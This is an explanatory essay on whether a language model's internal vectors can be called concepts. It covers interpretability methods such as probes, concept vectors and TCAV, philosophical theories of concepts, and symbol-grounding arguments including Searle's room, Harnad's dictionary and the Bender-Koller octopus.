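# Whether a Language Model's Internal Representations Can Be Called Concepts

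## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In the field called interpretability, researchers try to work out what happens inside these models between the question and the answer. They regularly report that a model contains concepts, such as those of a country, a bridge or an emotion. Philosophers, psychologists and some of the researchers disagree about whether "concept" is the right word.

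In July 2026, the news and opinion site The Free Press used an example to explain a finding by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Someone asks Claude for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, and the model outputs "red" without the word "Mars" appearing anywhere. According to the article, a chunk of numbers inside the model "corresponds to the concept we call 'Mars'", and the same chunk might also be used for a question about the planet named after the Roman god of war. The Mars example is the journalist's illustration, while Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a case in which an unspoken "spider" is behind a correct answer about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs.

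Even if the numbers are there and do what the researchers report, it is a further step to say that the model has the concept of Mars. The Free Press's wording does not go that far, since "the concept we call Mars" could be ours alone, with the numbers merely matching it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the announcement, write of "vector representations of specific concepts", which can be read either way. Anthropic went further in its publicity, writing that Claude can "silently perform reasoning steps in its head", a line quoted in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). That line describes a thinker, while the Free Press's wording describes a match between some numbers and a human word. Critics object to going beyond the match. They argue that a person's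 concept of Mars has ties to a reddish point in the night sky, to photographs, and perhaps to a remembered school lesson, and that a model has nothing of the kind.

### How a language model turns text into numbers

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on the list. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a list of numbers that typically has several thousand entries, according to *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face. At first, the vector reflects little more than which token it stands for.

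The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Part of each update comes from attention, a mechanism that mixes in information from other positions in the text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention allows the vector for "it" to pick up information from "class". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token on its list. Given "To be or not to", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "be". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

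An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while processing one piece of text. Activations are temporary, and a different sentence produces different ones. The weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay the same from one text to the next. People keep their concepts while thinking of something else, so if a model has a concept of Mars, that concept cannot just be the activation that occurred during one question about planets. It would have to be something lasting, such as the model's disposition to produce and use the same pattern whenever Mars is relevant.

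Training sets the weights. In the main phase, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, often trillions of words, and at each position the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. A formula called the loss measures how badly it did. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 for the right token costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. An algorithm then nudges the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. A second phase, post-training, uses example conversations and human rankings of answers to turn the resulting text-completer into an assistant. At no stage does anyone write in an entry for Mars. As Anthropic (2025)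 put it, models "learn their own strategies to solve problems", and the strategies are inscrutable to the developers when they arrive.

A language model's training objective does not settle whether it has concepts. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot have concepts. This inference ignores post-training and treats the training objective as a full account of what the system learned to do. Training could produce concepts as a by-product, but that possibility is not evidence that it did, and finding out requires studying the trained model.

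Many of these systems are no longer trained on text alone, though critics often describe them that way. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "LLM" for models that may process images as well as language and computer code. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues' paper, Claude recognises a picture of a face, and Google's Gemini models also process sound. An argument that assumes a system has been trained only on text may still be sound for such systems, but it needs a different premise to apply to models that also handle images or sound.

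### What kind of thing a concept is

Philosophers have never settled what a concept is, and the three main views give "the model has a concept of Mars" three different meanings.

One view holds that concepts are mental representations, meaning particular items in a mind that stand for things and combine into thoughts. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, held that thinking works much as a computer does, by operating on symbols in an inner language. On this view, a model has the concept of Mars if it contains a state that stands for Mars and plays the same role in its processing that such symbols play in thought. Evidence from inside the model is therefore directly relevant to whether it has the concept. A model could answer every question about Mars correctly and still lack the concept if it produced the answers without using such a state.

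Others, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, hold that having a concept is having an ability or a set of abilities. Someone who has the concept of Mars can tell Mars from Venus, draw the right conclusions from "Mars has two moons", and notice when someone has confused the planet with the god. On this view, an internal pattern is not itself the concept. It is at most part of what makes the ability possible, as a muscle is part of what makes swimming possible. The relevant evidence is performance on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. But the view leaves open which abilities are required. If one of them is finding Mars in the night sky, a model that processes only text lacks the concept, as do many people.

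The remaining view descends from Gottlob Frege's account of sense. It treats concepts as abstract objects, as numbers are on some accounts. They are not located in brains or machines, and any number of thinkers can grasp the same one. On this view, a report that researchers found the concept of Mars inside Claude would, if read literally, be as confused as a report that they found the number seven inside a calculator. The sensible question is whether the model grasps the concept, and what its internal states contribute to that. This view also draws very fine distinctions between concepts. "The fourth planet from the sun" and "the planet named after the Roman god of war" both describe Mars, but someone can know one description without the other, so a Fregean counts them as two ways of thinking about it. A pattern of numbers that appears for both descriptions does not obviously amount to a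 grasp of either.

A working definition that is fairly neutral among the three views is that a concept is what a thinker uses to sort, recognise and reason about a kind of thing. This definition emphasises use, so it suits the first two views better than Frege's. It also assumes a thinker, and calling a language model a thinker would settle part of the dispute by definition. The question is therefore whether anything in the model does the sorting, recognising and reasoning in a way that justifies calling it a concept.

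### Four claims about hunger

Mars is an easy example because nobody supposes that having the concept of Mars involves being a planet. Hunger is harder because people learn the word partly by feeling hungry, and it is easy to move from one claim about a model and hunger to a much stronger one without noticing. There are four such claims to distinguish.

The weakest claim is that the model *represents* hunger. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Researchers test for the information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from the model's activations, and checking that it works on new sentences. For example, a probe might distinguish the activations for "she had not eaten since Tuesday" from those for "she had just got up from a long lunch". Researchers test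 for use by altering the state and observing the output. If removing the difference between those activations stops the model from continuing the first sentence with the woman looking for food, the model was relying on that difference.

Millière and Buckner add that a real representation must be capable of being wrong, and the two tests do not guarantee this. Their example is a state in a frog's brain that flies usually trigger and bees sometimes do. Unless the state's function is to track flies, responding to a bee is not an error, because the state is simply tracking flies-or-bees. The standard remedy is to ask what evolution or training selected the state for. Even with this addition, the standard is easy to meet. The stomach releases a hormone, ghrelin, that rises before meals and that the brain uses to regulate appetite. On most accounts the hormone level represents something about the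 body's need for food, but no one says that the stomach has a concept.

Saying that the model *has the concept* of hunger is a stronger claim. The model must use the same resource to tell hunger from thirst or nausea, to recognise hunger in a description that never uses the word, and to work out that a person on hunger strike is probably hungry but will refuse a meal. *J-Space* lists three requirements for claiming to have found an internal representation of a concept: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation across different contexts and operations. The third requirement is mainly what separates a concept from a mere detector. Philosophers have a related requirement, called systematicity, that anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A state that affected the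 output only in sentences about hungry dogs would be a representation of some sort, but a poor candidate for the concept of hunger.

*Understanding* hunger comes in degrees. A four-year-old has the concept but understands little about it, while a physiologist can explain why hunger comes in waves and what prolonged fasting does to the body. A model might understand a good deal in this explanatory sense. But people also say "you don't understand hunger" to someone who has never gone without food, meaning that the person lacks acquaintance with what hunger is like, even if they know the facts about it. Arguments over whether models "understand" often go wrong because one side means the ability to explain and the other means acquaintance.

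The last claim is that the model *is hungry*, meaning that it undergoes the state. Someone can be hungry without having the concept of hunger, as a newborn is, or have the concept without being hungry, as a nutritionist does straight after lunch. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could have moral status, make a similar point about feelings in their contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They write that merely thinking something is bad does not feel bad. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache list Claude's lack of a body and of a lasting memory for events in its own past among its key differences from a human mind. Anthropic states in its post that the experiments "don't show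 Claude can have experiences".

An experiment may support one of these claims without supporting the others. If changing an activation changes the output, that is good evidence about representation, some evidence about concepts if the effect holds across many tasks, and almost no evidence about hunger pangs. The serious objection to separating the claims is that they may not be independent for some concepts. Perhaps nobody can have the full concept of hunger without having been hungry. That thesis needs its own evidence, which has to come largely from studying people.

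### Symbols, meaning and two kinds of grounding

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and meaning is what they are about. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" shows that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. The gap between syntax and meaning looks even wider in a language model, because the model receives only token numbers. The number for "hungry" has nothing to do with hunger, and training would go just as well if engineers shuffled the numbering of the whole vocabulary beforehand. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters he cannot read, relies on the same distinction.

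The model does have information about how words are used. "Hungry" turns up near "eat", "dinner" and "starving", and rarely near "carburettor". A distributional representation is one that a system learns from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The method captures a surprising amount, but words with different meanings can occur in similar contexts. "Hungry" and "full" are opposites, yet simple versions of the technique place them close together because both occur in talk of meals. Modern models compute a new vector for each word in each sentence and can use much more information, but when they learn from text, they still start from how words occur with other words.

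In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its usual name, the grounding problem. A person who tried to learn a first language from a dictionary would go from one unknown word to others and never reach the things the words stand for. Harnad proposed tying some of the symbols to the senses, and perhaps for that reason later writers have used "grounding" to mean two different things.

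*Referential grounding* is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing in the world, such as Mars rather than Venus or nothing at all. *Sensorimotor grounding* is a representation's connection to perception and bodily action, such as the link between "hungry" and a tightening stomach or reaching for bread. A person can have the first with very little of the second. Most people who have heard of Neptune have never seen it, but they still refer to it when they use its name. A system can also have sensorimotor grounding without representing a particular thing. For example, a robot that turns its camera towards any small red light links sensing to movement, but it need not represent Mars as opposed to red lights in general.

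Training on images therefore provides part of sensorimotor grounding: it gives a model some connection to what cameras record, but not a body that has needs and can act on them. Whether it also helps make the model's representations refer to particular things is a separate question, and the answer depends on what fixes reference.

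## What researchers mean when they call a vector a concept

Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of "concept". In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature uses both "concept" and "feature" unclearly and inconsistently. Papers that define "concept" variously use it to mean a piece of information, a hidden cause of the text, or a phrase that a person can read. Under these definitions, a vector is not itself a concept, although researchers often talk as if it were.

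### Three definitions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can appear in different contexts. Their examples include "a dog" and "words of praise". The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on context, but the concept of a financial institution is the same wherever it occurs. A concept in this sense need not have a description in any human language, so a property that a model uses to sort texts can qualify even if nobody has a word for it.

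The survey uses a separate term, "feature", for a structure in the model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and influences the output related to that concept. The structure may be a single direction or a more complicated shape, such as a curved surface. A vector that researchers have matched to lemons would therefore be a feature, and the concept would be the unit of information it corresponds to. The survey is inconsistent, though, because one passage reserves "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, which leaves no word for the structure behind a concept that they can't.

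Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from the text instead. They assume that hidden variables generate what people write, and they define a concept as one of these variables. Tense is a concept in this sense, with values such as past and present, and so is sentiment. Each variable zᵢ has a fixed number of possible values, and each value has to be an attribute that people can interpret. The model receives only the words so far, x, and never the variables themselves. The paper's main theorem states that, under certain assumptions, the model's internal representation f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of log probabilities:

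f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(zₗ | x)] + b

Here A is a matrix of mixing weights and b is a constant. This means the activations encode how likely it is, given the words so far, that the sentence is in the past tense, that its tone is positive, and so on. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the context leaves almost no doubt about the hidden variables, which seems doubtful for short or ambiguous texts. Even if the theorem holds, the concepts belong to the process that produced the text, and the model contains estimates of them.

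*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of methods for labelling the parts of a model, uses "concept" to mean the label itself, a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned to represent. The pattern might be words beginning with "anti-" or the names of capital cities. Researchers often get such descriptions from a second language model. They give it the text fragments that most strongly activate some part of the first model, and it outputs a phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". These descriptions can be inaccurate. One project labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its label. The predictions scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is a perfect match, for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons.

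None of the three definitions of a concept requires a body, memories of a personal past or understanding. Liu and colleagues open their paper by asking whether a model that learns only from language can develop concepts grounded in the real world, but their definition does not require grounding. So if a researcher uses any of these definitions to report a "concept of hunger" in a model, the model's lack of a body does not refute the claim.

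The definitions conflict over whether people must be able to interpret or name a concept. Feldhus and Kopf require concepts to be interpretable by humans, as do Liu and colleagues, while Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a property that only some concepts have. If a concept has to be interpretable by humans, every concept found in a model will look human, so the resemblance is no evidence that the model divides up the world as people do. The broader definition avoids this problem, but it makes the claim that a model has concepts much less surprising, since any system that reuses information across contexts will meet that definition.

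### A vector for lemons

The arithmetic behind a concept vector is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that a model's activations at some layer contain three numbers instead of several thousand. Two texts about lemons produce the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two texts about other things produce (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The lemon texts average (4, 1, 1) and the others average (1, 2, 1). The difference between the averages is the concept vector:

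(4, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (3, −1, 0)

The vector's first entry is large because the lemon texts had higher first numbers on average, and its third entry is zero because both groups had the same average third number.

To score a new text, a researcher multiplies its activation by the vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results. An activation of (4, 0, 1) scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 12. An activation of (1, 2, 5) scores 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. The original lemon texts score 8 and 14, and the other two score 2 and 0. A reasonable cut-off is 6, halfway between the group averages of 11 and 1. By that standard, the first new text is about lemons and the second is not.

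Steering changes an activation by adding a multiple of the same vector. Half of the vector is (1.5, −0.5, 0), and adding it to (1, 2, 5) gives (2.5, 1.5, 5), which scores 6, exactly the cut-off. Adding the whole vector would give (4, 1, 5), which scores 11, the same as the average lemon text. Adding any vector to an activation raises the activation's score on that vector, so the change in the model's output is more informative than the higher score. If the model was about to finish a soup recipe with "a pinch of salt" and now finishes it with "a squeeze of lemon", that would be some evidence that the vector influences output about lemons.

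Until someone checks the output, the calculation shows only that the two lemon activations differed, on average, from the other two along this direction. Almost any two groups of texts, even randomly chosen ones, will differ along some direction. If both lemon texts happened to be recipes and the other two were not, (3, −1, 0) may be a vector for recipes.

The method also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. If so, the score measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the vector changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings. Simple probes and steering often work, which supports it, but researchers have also found representations that do not fit a single direction, including some spread over several interacting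 parts of the activation space.

### Sensitivity, specificity and causal effect

A vector needs to pass three further tests before "lemon" is a fair label for it. Barez and colleagues describe the same tests for matching a neuron to the concept of blue. The neuron should be strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

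A sensitive lemon vector scores high on lemon-related texts that researchers did not use to construct it. To check that the vector detects more than the spelling l-e-m-o-n, these should include texts without the word, such as a description of someone squeezing a sour yellow fruit over fish, and perhaps French texts about a *citron*.

Specificity means scoring low on everything else, including limes, yellow paint and defective cars called lemons. This is hard to achieve because most texts are not about lemons. Suppose one text in a thousand is, and the vector scores above the cut-off on 99% of lemon texts and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 texts, 99 lemon texts and 999 others will score above the cut-off, so about nine in ten of the texts above it are not about lemons. A researcher who reads only the highest-scoring examples could easily miss these errors.

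The causal test is to intervene on the vector. Adding it should make the model more likely to mention lemons, and removing it should make the model's answers about lemons worse without affecting its answers about trains. A successful intervention does not show that the vector is the whole mechanism behind a behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across several layers and components.

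A vector that passes all three tests has a good claim to represent lemons by the field's ordinary standards. Whether it is a concept is less clear, because a model must be able to use a concept across different kinds of task. Steering with the vector might make a model mention lemons constantly even if the model didn't use the vector to work out that lemon juice will curdle hot milk. The same is true of vectors matched to fear and other emotions.

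### Defining a concept by pointing at examples

The practice of defining a concept through examples goes back to work on image classifiers, networks that assign photographs to categories. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early and influential version, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), to answer questions such as whether a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes.

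A user of TCAV collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and runs both through the network. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations at some layer, and the vector perpendicular to the boundary between them becomes the concept vector for "striped". This differs slightly from taking the difference of the averages, but the idea is the same. For each photograph x of a zebra, TCAV next computes

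S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation, h is the rest of the network's calculation of the zebra score, and v is the concept vector. S(x) is positive if a tiny step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The final TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this happens.

The method needs few examples, and some published experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. It confirmed several expected results, such as that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines. But Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images will also produce a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison. They accept a vector only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value at which a step along the vector raises the category's score for half the photographs.

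The statistical test rules out meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes may not mean what its label suggests. Kim and colleagues built a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they connect to the suits and ties that a chief executive may wear. Ranking pictures this way can reveal biases in the example photographs, as they point out, but the result also shows how easily a vector labelled "CEO" could represent business clothes.

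TCAV estimates how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Kim and colleagues describe two separate spaces, one for the network's internal values and another for human concepts, and they treat interpretation as a translation from the first to the second. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the network itself has a concept of stripes in any demanding sense. Later reports can omit this caveat when they state that researchers "found the concept" inside a model.

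### What a set of examples leaves open

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) raises a general objection to specifying a concept by examples. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning. The photographs in a TCAV experiment are a small part of an extension, and they don't determine the meaning. Four texts about lemons are also texts about sour yellow fruit and about things that grow on trees. More examples would exclude some of these alternatives, but any finite set will fit more than one concept. Even a complete extension might not determine the meaning, since two ways of thinking can pick out the same thing, as the two descriptions of Mars do.

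Räz ties concepts to abilities and does not require a system to have mental states or consciousness to possess them. For a network, possessing the meaning of "cat" would include representing some of the relevant inferences, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. He thinks there is evidence that networks learn relations of this kind. In one study, researchers found units that responded to aeroplanes in a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, although "aeroplane" was not one of its categories. Räz questions whether "aeroplane" is the right label for what these units detect, because the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which usually coincides with an aeroplane in photographs of hangars.

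Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, illustrates the same problem with basketballs. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the data, the vector for "basketball" may instead be a vector for "orange". The obvious remedy is to add blue basketballs and oranges. As Räz acknowledges, TCAV allows this because users can choose their own examples. But users have to think of the possible confusion first, which is hard when it involves a property that people never notice.

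Räz's other remedy is to combine methods. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Räz recommends robustness analysis, a practice from population biology with the slogan "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". For example, a researcher might apply TCAV to a network along with feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates some part of the network as strongly as possible. If both methods point to stripes, they provide better evidence together than either does alone. Räz adds that agreement never gives absolute confirmation, because the analysis is only as good as the methods it combines.

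Using several methods together helps more when they go wrong for different reasons. Two techniques that use the same thirty photographs will both be affected by any quirks in those photographs, and someone still has to look at the generated image and decide what it shows. Synthetic data, which Räz also proposes, seems more direct because it lets researchers separate properties that usually occur together. For a language model, they could write hundreds of pairs of texts that differ only in whether the fruit is a lemon or a lime. A vector that distinguishes the two texts in each pair cannot be a vector for recipes, though it might still respond to the word rather than the fruit.

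In principle, Räz's objection applies to people as well as to models. He connects the aeroplane case to W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, a problem Quine raised about translating what other people say. Children also learn "lemon" from a limited number of lemons. The objection is a good reason to distrust a researcher's label until someone has tested the alternatives, but it is weak evidence that there is no concept behind the label.

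### From single units to directions

For a time, researchers hoped to find concepts in individual units of a network, such as one unit for wheels and another for grass. Freiesleben examined the evidence for this using two conditions. A part of a network represents a concept if it activates in response to instances of the concept (coactivation) and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role).

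Most of the evidence on coactivation came from network dissection, which compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region that a person has labelled as, say, an aeroplane. Agreement is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The developers counted a unit as a detector for a concept if agreement was at least 4%, and even the best examples they displayed reached only about 30%. In ResNet, the network they considered the most interpretable, only a small fraction of the units passed the 4% threshold. Up to 37 units matched "aeroplane".

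The results on functional role were no better. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected category by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. A small loss is ambiguous because other units may perform the same function. Freiesleben predicts that removing all 37 aeroplane units would still do little harm, but this is not an experimental result. Overall, he concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that they probably do not store the human ones in single units.

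Freiesleben's evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, but Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, where a single neuron often responds to several things that a person would consider unrelated. A popular but still unproven explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. This is one reason researchers now look for directions that combine many neurons. Freiesleben's two conditions still apply to those directions, although his conclusion about single units does not. A vector that nobody has tried removing has so far met at most one of the conditions.

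### How far this is from a human concept

Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that the features researchers recover from language models "fall far short of human concepts". Shani uses a definition from cognitive science, in which a concept is a mental representation that lets people categorise things, supports generalisation and communication, and stays stable across encounters and individuals. Human concepts also combine systematically. The architecture of today's language models does not require their features to combine this way or to be the same from one model to the next. Shani would like developers to build explicit concepts into models instead of searching for them afterwards.

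Shani disagrees less with Barez and colleagues than the wording suggests, because a feature can correspond to a reusable unit of information without meeting Shani's standard. That standard is higher, but like the interpretability definitions, it does not mention the senses, the body or personal memory. Shani adds requirements that researchers can test, in particular systematic combination and stability.

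On stability, Shani cites findings that only a fraction of the features from sparse autoencoders recur after retraining with a different random starting point. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts, and Barez and colleagues list this kind of instability among its failure modes. The findings may therefore reflect the tool more than the model, and Shani's inference that the recovered structure belongs to individual models seems premature. The evidence on combination is more worrying. Shani cites a study in which language models often relied on memorised patterns and did worse as tasks required more complex combinations. But the study is from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

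Even a vector that matched a human concept very well would leave out much of what people want to know about a model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which aims to find out which concepts a system is using, such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge", from propositional interpretability, which aims to find out what the system believes, wants or supposes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition would still not show whether the system has it as a goal, treats it as a fact or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

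A system might have concepts without reasoning with them. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association. They note that this view fits well with conceptual interpretability, since associations can hold between concepts. On this view, a model could go from "lemon" to "sour" without inferring anything about a lemon.

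Chalmers also uses "representation" more strictly than is common in AI research, where the word can refer to any pattern of internal activity. For him, a representation has to stand for something else, such as Paris, cats or happiness. The three tests of the lemon vector use only text, as both input and output. A vector could pass all three by tracking how people write about lemons, without standing for the fruit.

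## Whether representations learned from text refer to anything

Three well-known thought experiments are meant to show that symbols alone are not enough to refer to things such as lemons or to understand anything about them. People often cite the three together, but each rests on different premises and supports a different conclusion.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters by their shape. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running the program wouldn't make it understand Chinese either.

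Searle's argument is about understanding, and it assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. The standard objection, the systems reply, denies that premise. Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, much as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. His critics think the system would then be inside his head, but he couldn't tell what it understands. Even if Searle's argument succeeds, the symbols might still refer to something, since a state could stand for lemons in a system that understands nothing about them. Searle later argued that only beings capable of consciousness have states that are truly about anything. That would extend his conclusion to reference, but it is an additional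 premise.

Harnad's grounding problem is about reference. The original version of his example imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Harnad pointed out that codebreakers who deciphered ancient scripts from texts alone, unlike this learner, already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. His argument assumes both that the system has only the relations among symbols to go on and that these relations cannot settle what the symbols stand for. He concluded that the symbols would have no meaning without an outside reader.

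*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) objects that Harnad's remedy of tying symbols to the senses connects one kind of internal representation to another. It doesn't explain how the sensory kind comes to be about the world. The usual reply on behalf of language models disputes Harnad's first premise. The people who wrote the training text had experience of lemons and planets, so the text is already connected to those things, and a model that learns from it may inherit those connections.

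The octopus thought experiment comes from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and sends replies of its own. It has never seen the objects the castaways discuss. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and their key premise is that nobody can learn this relation from the form of the messages alone. Their conclusion is about reference and understanding other speakers, not consciousness.

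Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version of the example the castaways may never notice the switch. Without the prediction, the example relies on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing, however good they are.

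The main reply to the octopus thought experiment is that form and meaning are hard to separate. Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened, and words for things that go together in the world tend to occur together in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that text carries information about the world it describes. They are probably right, but carrying information about something isn't enough to refer to it, since tree rings carry information about past rainfall and no one thinks they refer to it.

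### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for systems that use vectors instead of symbols. They ask how lists of numbers, which a model transforms only by arithmetic, could refer to things in the world without an outside interpreter. They think the debate has become confused because researchers use "grounding" for five different relations.

A system's representation of dogs can illustrate all five kinds of grounding. Referential grounding connects it to actual dogs, and sensorimotor grounding connects it to how a dog looks. Relational grounding connects it to representations of related notions, such as "pet" and "furry". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by "dog", such as asking each other to rephrase. Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts about dogs. An early example was MYCIN,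 a program for diagnosing blood infections by looking up a patient's symptoms in a base of medical facts and rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude by elimination that only referential grounding can solve the problem. The other four kinds of grounding all connect representations to other representations. A mental image of a dog, for example, has to be about dogs before it can help anything else refer to them, and the same is true of an entry in a knowledge base or an understanding shared by two speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they license. Supporters of conceptual role semantics, who hold that a representation gets its meaning from its role in inference, would extend that exception much further.

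### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière take the conditions for reference from theories that philosophers developed for animals and people. The first condition is causal. The system has to use a state that carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about the fire that causes it.

The second condition is historical, and it makes error possible. According to the leading account of biological function, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped past animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise didn't help those animals survive or reproduce. Teleological theories of content apply the same reasoning to representations. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for responding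 to edges. When they respond to the edges of an illusory triangle, their response is an error. Learning can also give a state a function within a single lifetime.

Language models can meet the causal condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people know about enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has come into contact with it, but people's thoughts can still refer to it because they learned of it through a chain of other people.

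The historical condition is harder to meet. In the first phase of training, a prediction succeeds if it matches the next token, whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training. In their simplified example, judges pick the more truthful answer from each pair, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this process because they carry information about the facts. If the model then outputs that Mars is blue, it has failed by a standard that depends on Mars and not just on text. The model doesn't have to be right every time, since a state can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform.

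Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction might be enough for reference in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Its activations encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that games have unusually strict rules. Another reason not to generalise from Othello is that a record of the moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas no amount of writing about lemons fully determines what lemons are like.

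### What human feedback selects for

Whether post-training connects a model to the facts depends on what the training rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, then adjust the language model to earn high predicted ratings. This directly rewards predicted approval, so if most raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour the false answer. One could then argue that the function of the relevant states is to track what raters will accept. The frog example raises the same kind of problem, because the frog's brain state might represent flies or flies-or-bees.

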